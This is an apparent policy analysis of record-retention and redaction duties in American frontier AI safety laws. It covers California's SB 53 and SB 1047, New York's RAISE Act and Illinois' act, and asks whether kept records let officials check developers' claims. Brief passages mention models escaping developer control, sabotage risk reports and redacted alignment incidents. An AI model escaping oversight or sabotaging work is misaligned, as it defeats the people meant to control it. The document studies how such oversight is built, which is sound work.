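# Record retention and unredacted-copy duties in frontier AI safety laws

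## Frontier AI safety laws and the records they rely on

Frontier AI safety laws govern the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws. Each company decides how to test its models and guard against disaster, but it must write down its approach, publish it and follow it. Publishing some passages would be dangerous or would harm the company's business, so a company may redact them if it keeps the unredacted text, the only complete version, for five years.

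All three statutes define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Other laws deal with problems such as biased hiring software and bad medical advice from a chatbot.

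### Who the laws cover

The definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training the developer uses to adjust the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

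The laws do not cover businesses that merely use AI. A bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model is not a frontier developer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. The legislative tracking firm MultiState (2025) named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the companies SB 53 targets.

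The threshold measures the computing power used in training, so a model below it falls outside the laws however capable it is. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

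### What developers publish and what they may remove

The main document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers have to write. A developer must explain in it how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using the developer's own models inside the company. SB 53 lists ten topics but sets no standard for any of them. A developer only has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risk, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

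A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. But because the developer chooses its commitments, a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. New York's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, which may give New York officials more to hold a company to.

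The second document is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, it mainly lists the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that companies commonly publish alongside a model. Large developers do not have to publish the full assessments.

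Developers may redact either document to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, a framework might commit a company to hold back any model that scores above a cut-off on a test of biological weapons knowledge. Publishing the test questions could help someone build a weapon, and publishing the cut-off could show an attacker where the safeguards begin. The company may remove both if the redaction is necessary. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. No official approves the redaction beforehand.

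### What the attorney general does

Under all three laws, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue over the duties to publish and report, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The attorney general's staff can investigate companies, and the office can seek civil penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. Enforcement differs for some other duties. Agencies in New York and Illinois can levy daily fines on a large frontier developer that fails to register, and SB 53 allows attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins a case under its whistleblower protections.

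Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban makes the retained records more important, because a redacted passage may show that a published sentence was untrue.

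Agencies other than the attorneys general handle most day-to-day contact with the companies. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Illinois uses its emergency management agency, and its attorney general also receives incident reports. None of the three laws requires an attorney general to look at the text a developer has redacted.

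### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024 (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*). It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and its equivalent of the framework was a "safety and security protocol". The bill would have required developers to keep a full copy of that protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to let the attorney general see it (California Legislature, *SB 1047*).

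Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which described its principles as rooted in an ethos of "trust but verify", a phrase since applied to later frontier AI laws.

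The fullest account of the idea is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026). AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address this dilemma, the report proposes that companies generate evidence. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

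Both halves have to function. If the state cannot check, then a company is writing its own rules and marking its own work. (Cuéllar co-led the working group and is also among the Carnegie report's writers, and has since joined Anthropic, so the account comes partly from the people who designed the approach.)

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the working group's report. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, with publication "in redacted form" to protect intellectual property. By September, according to the committee's analysis, its drafters had dropped independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures,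 sending them to the state as confidential summaries instead. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it came into force on 1 January 2026.

### New York's two texts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two very different versions, which commentary often confuses. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the first, which the legislature passed in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and which was modeled more closely on SB 1047. Its text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It required them to keep the complete safety and security protocol, along with test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the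 tests, and to show the protocol to state officials on request.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this first text on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), having already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a memorandum issued with the signature described the bill's broad obligations as imposed "without adequate specificity". The replacement, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), adopted California's definitions and most of its wording. It dropped the broad duty to keep protocols and test records in favour of California's narrow duty to keep only what a developer redacts. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result because it harmonised the two states' rules and spared developers a patchwork.

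The first text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird gave that date at the time, and so does Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), an online copy of the state code. The replacement cleared the second chamber of the legislature on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). So the first text was formally in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March.

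Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists those eight days as a "grace period", but neither version of the act contains one. The replacement immediately moved the start date to 1 January 2027, when it also repeals the old article. The gap probably has little practical importance. Still, the first text's duties applied before a company deployed a frontier model, so on paper a large developer that released one in New York during the gap owed the state the full set of records. The replacement has no clause preserving or cancelling duties that arose then.

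### Illinois, and where things stood in December 2026

Illinois was third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify a yearly audit by an independent third party as its main novelty. Registration and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for the transparency report or the duty to keep redacted text, so both also appear to begin in 2027.

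In early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three laws in force. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine regard the three together as a de facto national standard, since the big developers release their models everywhere, and OpenAI has endorsed the arrangement. The federal government could still undo that standard. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge too burdensome, and the firm's lawyers wrote that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

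### What the kept records are for

Soon after SB 53 passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was writing only about California, before Illinois legislators added their audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are much more hopeful about SB 53, but they too think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

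If the company that blacked out its cut-off for biological weapons knowledge later released a model that scored above it, the kept text would show the cut-off. It is less certain that any record would still show the score, because a developer must keep what it removed from its published documents, and those contain only summaries of the tests. California's law also gives nobody a standing duty to read the kept text, so the attorney general would look only if prompted by an accident, a complaint or a news story.

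Do records kept on those terms let anyone verify what a developer claims, or do they help only once somebody already suspects a violation?

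## The broad duty to keep full protocols and test records

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both required a developer to keep its whole safety and security protocol, with a dated record of every revision. They also required it to record its safety tests and results and keep those records for the same period. Under either bill, the company with the blacked-out cut-off would have had to keep the model's score as well. The broad duty never took effect in California and was formally in force in New York for only eight days, but it is the fullest record-keeping duty that either legislature has passed for frontier AI.

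### The protocol and its revisions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write its protocol before it started training a model. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, review it every year and put senior staff in charge of compliance. It also had to keep an unredacted copy, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions".

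The dates matter because a company can rewrite its own rules. Suppose a protocol forbids the release of any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. In May the company raises the cut-off to 70%, and in June it releases a model that scored 60%. SB 1047 would have required the company to publish the revised protocol within 30 days, but if it redacted the number in both versions, the public would see no change. An investigator who had only the current text would conclude that the model passed. The dated versions would show that it would have failed in April, and the investigator could then ask whether anyone already knew the score when the company moved the cut-off. (The same dates would help the company if it had made the change a year before the model existed.)

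The first RAISE text, as AGORA reproduces it, copied this clause almost word for word but defined a protocol more loosely. The original version, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, had followed California in requiring rules precise enough for a third party to check compliance. The version that passed in June omitted this requirement, so an official could have obtained every dated version of a company's protocol and still found no rule specific enough for the company to have violated.

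### Creating a record and keeping one

The test clause matters most, because a protocol records only what a company intended to do. SB 1047 required a developer to assess, before releasing a model or putting it to ordinary use, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer had to record the specific tests and results behind that assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". New York's wording was nearly identical.

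This duty would have required companies to create records. An ordinary retention rule only stops a company from discarding records it already has, so a company that writes little down can easily comply. Suppose engineers post a model's test score in a chat channel and later delete the test scripts. A retention rule that covered the channel would preserve the score. The test clause would have required the company to write up the test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, and having no write-up when an investigator asked for one would itself have been a violation.

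A score also means little without details of how the test was run. A model may do badly on a weapons test because it knows little about weapons, or because the testers gave it one attempt and no search tools. With a full record of the test, an expert advising the investigator could tell these cases apart, even if rerunning the test years later were difficult.

The clause required developers to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", and only for the tests they used in the assessment. A company that ran a test, disliked the result and relied on a different test could argue that the first test fell outside the duty. New York's original version would have covered "any assessment of the frontier model", but the version that passed covered only assessments that the act or the company's own protocol required. Neither bill required a developer to record its reasons for releasing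 a model.

SB 1047 also required some records that the first RAISE text did not, as the table shows.

| Record | SB 1047 | First RAISE text | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted protocol | Yes | Yes | What the company committed to, including the blacked-out parts |
| Dates of revisions | Yes | Yes | Which version applied on the day of a release or an incident |
| Details of tests | Tests used to assess critical harm | Tests used in assessments that the act or the protocol required | What the company tested, and how seriously |
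| Test results | Same tests | Same tests | What the company knew when it released the model |
| Unredacted audit report | Yes | No | What an outside auditor had found |
| Employees' internal complaints and the company's responses | Yes, for at least seven years | No | Whether anyone had warned the company |

### How long, and with what penalty

Except for employees' complaints, SB 1047 would have required companies to keep the records for as long as the model was in "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years. If a model stayed on the market for three years, the company would have had to keep its test records until eight years after release. It is unclear how long a company would have had to keep records about a model that it used only internally. New York avoided this problem by defining deployment to include the developer's own use.

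New York's penalties were also simpler. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if the only violation was failing to keep the records. SB 1047 allowed larger fines, of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model and 30% for repeat violations, but only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A California developer that kept no test records but caused no harm or imminent threat therefore risked a court order but no fine. After a disaster, a court could still consider the quality of the developer's documentation when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

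### How filing became keeping

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, discusses an earlier draft of SB 1047 that required developers to send their protocols to a new state Frontier Model Division and to send any updated version within ten business days. That draft had no clause about keeping a copy, presumably because the state would have one. The protocol also had to identify, before training began, the specific tests that would show the model was safe enough, and describe the testing in enough detail for others to replicate it.

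Senator Wiener removed the division in August, after stakeholders complained about excessive overhead. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would now publish a redacted protocol and show the attorney general the full one on request. The amendments also required developers to record specific tests before deployment instead of before training. Calvin wrote that testing can be iterative, and a developer may not be able to specify its tests at the start.

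That is a good reason, since nobody can design the final tests for a model that does not exist yet. But the change also weakened a safeguard, because a company that names its tests before training cannot quietly drop one that the model later fails. The final bill kept some of this protection by requiring the protocol to identify a testing procedure.

The new wording also came late, which left little time to debate a record-keeping clause. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) dates the last two amended texts to 19 and 22 August, and the legislature finished passing the bill on 29 August.

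### What supporters and opponents argued

Few people seem to have argued about the record-keeping duty. The June 2024 committee analysis quotes letters from supporters and opponents, and none of the quoted passages discusses record keeping. Supporters wrote about sensible guardrails. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained of "vague and impractical" requirements and of liability for other people's misuse of a model. Even the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favors the bill, gives the clause on test records only half a sentence, calling it a duty to "keep track of the details" of testing.

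The committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to have similar procedures for assessing risk. If they did, writing the assessments down should not have added much work, though a write-up that an outsider can follow takes more effort than an internal note.

In New York, the closest thing to an objection came in a May 2025 joint letter from eight industry and policy groups, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It warned that developers could spend too much time on "fixed documentation criteria that may be obviated by technological progress". This is a weak argument against the test clause, which let developers choose their tests and only required them to document those tests.

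The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued more convincingly that the protocol would add "layers of busy work" and distract companies from the safety work they were already doing. That could well happen if no official ever read the companies' careful records.

Other opponents objected to different parts of the bill. The trade association CCIA (2025) objected to holding developers liable for what third parties did with their models. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) argued that the bill's yearly independent audits were unworkable because no adequate auditing industry existed to perform them.

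SB 1047 and the March version of New York's RAISE Act would have had an independent auditor check compliance every year, with access to unredacted material. Legislators removed the audits from the RAISE Act before it passed on 12 June. The Act still required companies to create and keep the records, but it did not require anyone to read them.

### Why New York dropped the duty

The record duties disappeared six months later, along with most of the bill. Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had seen the document, reports that Governor Hochul had crossed out the original text and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Hochul reportedly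 threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text.

From then on, the sponsors were negotiating from California's text and had to win any additions to it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists their gains, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office, and their major losses, such as the ban on releasing unsafe models. Neither list mentions test records. The duty to keep them was most likely dropped because it was in the text Hochul replaced and nobody made restoring it a priority. This is an inference, since no negotiator has publicly explained why these clauses were removed.

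One of the two documented reasons for the rewrite as a whole is Hochul's complaint that the bill was not specific enough. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a fuller passage from her approval message, in which she says the amendments would add published frameworks with "standardized criteria". Her complaint could be a fair criticism of the test clause, because the bill did not define "sufficient detail" or give any agency the power to define it. But it does not explain why the protocol clause had to be removed, since a duty to keep a dated, unredacted copy of a document is already very specific.

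The other reason, uniformity, explains the result better. Lobbyists argued that state laws should match, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and Hochul called the outcome a "unified benchmark". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change for the same reason. California's law had no broad duty, so a matching New York law could not have one either.

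Still, the case for uniform state rules is weaker for record keeping than for most other requirements. Two states can make incompatible demands about what a company must publish or when it must report, but a company can keep more records than California requires without breaking California's law. New York's duty would have added some cost without conflicting with that law.

Some accounts attribute the rewrite to industry pressure. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the rewrite would remove key provisions that tech companies opposed. The American Prospect described heavy spending on lobbying and wrote that Hochul "appears to have sided with the tech interests", but noted that the bill's supporters had held a fundraiser for her too. The industry pressure was real, but it does not show that companies wanted the test-record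 requirement removed. The opposition letters from May and June contain no such request.

### SB 53 and what came after

The July 2025 draft of California's second attempt already had the narrow duty instead of the broad one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that draft as "narrower than its predecessor", with a light-touch approach that relied on transparency, but did not explain why the test clause was missing. The drafters may have avoided the more demanding provisions of SB 1047 after its veto, but that is a guess. The committee quotes Newsom as objecting that the earlier bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which has little to do with keeping records.

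The July draft kept one trace of the old clause, requiring a developer to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. This was much weaker than requiring records that made reproduction possible, because a developer could comply by admitting that no outsider could reproduce them. Still, the answer would have been public, which might have embarrassed a developer into doing better. The enacted law's list of ten topics does not include reproducibility.

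The July draft would also have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, but the final law requires only summaries. Since the narrow duty applies to material that a developer cuts from its published documents, this change probably reduced what companies must keep as well as what the public can read.

New York may return to the subject. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November on a proposed second version of the law, which would add audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to scrutinize how companies develop their models. Auditors would read the records regularly, a check the first RAISE text lacked by the time it passed. But they could properly check a company's past tests only if the company had written them up, so the proposal would work much better with something like the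 old test clause.

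## The narrow duty to keep redacted passages

The three enacted laws replaced the broad duty with a short clause about redaction. The California Legislature wrote the clause for SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. New York's copy, codified in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), differs by little more than a few uses of the word "such", and the Illinois General Assembly changed even less.

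Commentators have paid little attention to this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank explainer, mentions that developers may redact their frameworks but omits that they must keep the redacted passages. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act, covers retention only for audit reports.

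### What the clause requires

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must publish the redaction's "character and justification" and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

The rule applies to all frontier developers, but it will rarely matter for the smaller ones because their transparency reports contain so little.

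The older bills allowed slightly different grounds for redaction. Neither listed cybersecurity or national security separately, and the first RAISE text, as AGORA reproduces it, also let companies protect the privacy of employees and customers. Both bills defined a trade secret. New York's definition covered only information that is valuable because others do not know it and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. SB 53 and the Illinois act leave the term undefined, but this may not matter much because courts would probably borrow the usual definition from state trade secret law.

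The enacted laws are stricter than SB 1047 and the first RAISE text in one respect, because they require a company to tell readers what kind of passage it removed and why. The company with the blacked-out cut-off, for example, might now have to add this note: "We have removed the test score above which we hold back a model, because an attacker could use it to probe our safeguards." Anyone reading the note learns that a numerical cut-off exists and that the company must still have it. The marked redactions in a document therefore give the public a list of what the company has to keep. The broad duty would have made a company keep much more, but outsiders would have had no such list of its test records.

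### When the five years begin

The clause does not specify when the five years begin. The most natural starting date is the day the developer publishes the redacted document, because that is when the redaction takes effect. A state could instead argue that the developer continues to redact for as long as the document stays on its website, so the five years begin only when the developer takes it down.

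The Illinois act supports the shorter reading. The same section requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Legislators evidently knew how to tie a retention period to the life of a model, but did not do so for redacted text.

If a company publishes a revised framework with the same cut-off blacked out, a new five-year period probably begins, because the company has redacted a new document. If the yearly review changes nothing, the original period probably keeps running. On that reading, a company that published its framework in January 2026 and never changed it could lawfully delete its record of the cut-off in January 2031, even if it was still using the cut-off to decide which models to release. It would presumably still have the number because its staff would need it, but the clause would no longer require the company to keep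 it.

### Drafts, dates and corrections

The older bills required a dated, unredacted *copy* of the protocol, but the enacted laws require only the unredacted *information*. A company could arguably comply by saving the removed sentences in a separate file, without noting where they belonged or when they were written. Most companies will probably save the whole document because that is easier. The clause doesn't cover drafts that a company never published, since it applies only to redactions in published documents.

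The missing dates are less of a problem because published versions are dated. In the earlier example, a company raised its cut-off from 50% to 70% shortly before it released a model that had scored 60%. The change is material, so the company would have to publish the revised framework. It would also have to keep the number it blacked out in each version, so an investigator could compare the two.

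The investigator might still be unable to tell whether the change came before the release. Suppose the company releases the model on 10 June and publishes the revised framework on 30 June, within the 30 days the law allows. It could say that it raised the cut-off on 1 June, and the narrow duty would not require it to keep any record that could disprove this. The broad duty would have required it to keep a dated record of the revision.

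Corrections are another gap. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a changelog two days later. The changelog lists several corrections and records that an earlier version had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. This is good practice, but the clause would not require a company to keep the text it had replaced, because replacing a passage is not redacting it.

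### Who decides what is necessary

The developer makes the initial decision on whether a redaction is necessary, and in most cases nobody will check it. The test is demanding on paper, since SB 1047 allowed "reasonably necessary" redactions and the enacted laws dropped "reasonably". If removing one number would protect a secret, it is hard to call removing the whole page necessary.

An attorney general could try to enforce that standard. The Illinois act penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework full of unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. But an official would usually need to read a passage to know whether the company had to remove it. The published justification may not help much, because a company can keep it vague if a fuller explanation would reveal the secret. The laws also set no penalty for failing to keep the removed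 text.

### Leaving something out instead of redacting it

The most important limit on the narrow duty is that it begins only when a developer redacts something, so a developer can avoid the duty by never including the sensitive material in a public document.

Suppose a company tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons and writes a 60-page internal assessment. It then publishes two paragraphs saying that it tested the model and found that it gives little help to people without scientific training. Since the law requires only "summaries", two paragraphs may well be enough. The company has not redacted anything, so it has no redaction to justify and can delete the 60 pages the next day without breaking the clause.

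A second company publishes its whole 60-page assessment with 20 pages blacked out. It has told the public far more, but it must describe and justify its redactions and keep the 20 pages for five years. The clause therefore creates more work for the more open company. The extra work is small, and I don't expect it to be the main reason any company chooses a summary, but it does discourage openness.

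Illinois requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but this format adds no information to the summaries.

A developer can also leave information out of its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", and it could arguably do so by saying that its experts compare test results with internal thresholds, without giving a number. SB 1047 would have made this difficult because it required a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check.

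New York's requirement to describe thresholds "in detail" may narrow the gap. If a court decided that this includes the numbers, a company that wanted to hide them would have to write them down, redact them and keep the unredacted copy. Developers will probably publish one framework for all three states, so New York's wording could lead them to keep more records everywhere, depending on how strictly New York officials read it.

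The clause largely does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because SB 53 requires no transparency report for them and the company does not publish the confidential summaries it sends to the state. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic calls "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. The narrow duty would not require a company to keep the test results for a model like this. The first RAISE text would have required it, because that text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment.

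A summary that leaves out an alarming result could violate the ban on misleading statements. But the best evidence of the omission would be the full assessment, which the clause does not require the company to keep.

Some companies will keep these records anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical AI development work once its models can automate AI research. These logs would go well beyond what the three states require, but a company can change a voluntary policy at any time.

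### One model under both duties

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027, publishes a transparency report with one redacted passage the same day, and withdraws the model on 1 March 2033. If the five years run from publication, the narrow duty ends on 1 March 2032, a year before the withdrawal. If the model contributed to an accident in the summer of 2032, the company could already have lawfully deleted its unredacted copy of the passage.

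The broad duty would run until 1 March 2038, five years after withdrawal. (Under the first RAISE text, the company would also have to stop using the model itself by March 2033, or the period would be longer.)

If the narrow duty's five years run from publication, the broad duty outlasts it by the time the model was available, which is six years here. Six years would be a long life for a commercial model. If the company withdrew the model after two years, the narrow duty would end three years after withdrawal and the broad duty five years after. If the narrow duty's five years instead begin when the company takes its report down, and it does so on the day it withdraws the model, both duties end on 1 March 2038. The starting date could therefore change the length of the narrow duty by years or not at all, but it would not change which documents the company has to keep.

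| Document | Narrow duty | Broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework (or protocol) | Only the redacted passages | Yes, with dated revisions, until 1 March 2038 |
| Redacted passage | Yes, until 1 March 2032 if the period runs from publication | Yes, if it comes from the protocol, until 1 March 2038 |
| Full assessment that the company published as a summary | No | The tests and results, until 1 March 2038, but not necessarily the reasoning |
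| Raw test log | No | Not necessarily the log itself, but the results and enough detail to repeat the test |

The broad duty also had a gap, shown in the last row. A raw log contains every question the testers asked and every answer the model gave, but neither older bill required companies to keep the answers. A company could have written up a score of 48% and thrown the answers away, and an investigator who suspected lenient grading would have had to run the test again. The broad duty also had no equivalent of the transparency report, so a passage redacted from such a report would have survived only if the same information appeared in the protocol or the test records.

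### How Anthropic redacts its documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and published several documents in 2026 that discuss or contain redactions. Its practice is only weak evidence of what other developers do, but it shows how the clause might work on real documents.

In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet SB 53. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is separate, and commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months about the dangers of its models and the safeguards it has in place.

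The policy's redaction rules resemble those in the state laws. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and to aim for a brief justification, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". The policy permits redaction for a broader range of reasons than the statutes do, including personal privacy and contracts with other companies, and its list of reasons is not exhaustive.

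Marked redactions vary in how much they tell readers. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, so readers learn that an appendix exists but not what it is about. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains in general terms that the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason weighs the company's interests against the public's, whereas under the state laws, the test is whether a redaction is necessary.

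Outsiders have seen some of what Anthropic removed. The nonprofit evaluator METR lists, among the evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a version of an Anthropic report with five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it less likely that a removed passage would disappear unnoticed.

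The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the company's conclusions. The reviewer must then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

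It is unclear whether the state laws require developers to keep the text redacted from these reports. The clause covers only documents that a developer publishes "to comply with" the law, and Risk Reports are voluntary. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to both the compliance framework and the redacted August report. The clause would presumably apply to the report's redactions if Anthropic relied on the report to meet part of its transparency duty. If the system card was sufficient on its own, Anthropic could lawfully delete the redacted passages at any time.

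Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review part of the August report, and it published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that the company had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude rated among the most informative about model alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Under the state laws, this would be a good argument that the full redaction was unnecessary, but only a reviewer who knows what the company removed could make it.

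Readers have even less information when a company leaves something out without marking it. The August report moderately reassured Thezvi, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

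## How an attorney general obtains the records

SB 1047 and the first RAISE text let the attorney general see a developer's full protocol on request. The enacted laws do not include this right, so an attorney general has to rely on general investigative powers that legislatures created for other purposes. Those powers are broad, but a company can slow the process by resisting.

### Access on request in the older bills

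SB 1047 required a developer to send the attorney general its redacted protocol and to give access to the unredacted version "upon request". The attorney general did not have to suspect a violation, give a reason or open an investigation. The same rule applied to the yearly audit report.

It did not apply to the test records, which no official had a right to see on request. The drafters may have overlooked this, because elsewhere the bill required operators of large computing clusters to keep certain records for seven years and provide them to the attorney general on request. In the example of the company that blacked out its cut-off, the attorney general could have obtained the cut-off by asking but might have needed a subpoena to get the model's score.

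The bill would have required a senior officer of the company to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year. The statement would have had to give the outcome of the company's risk assessment and describe the materials the officer had reviewed, so the attorney general would at least have known what to ask for.

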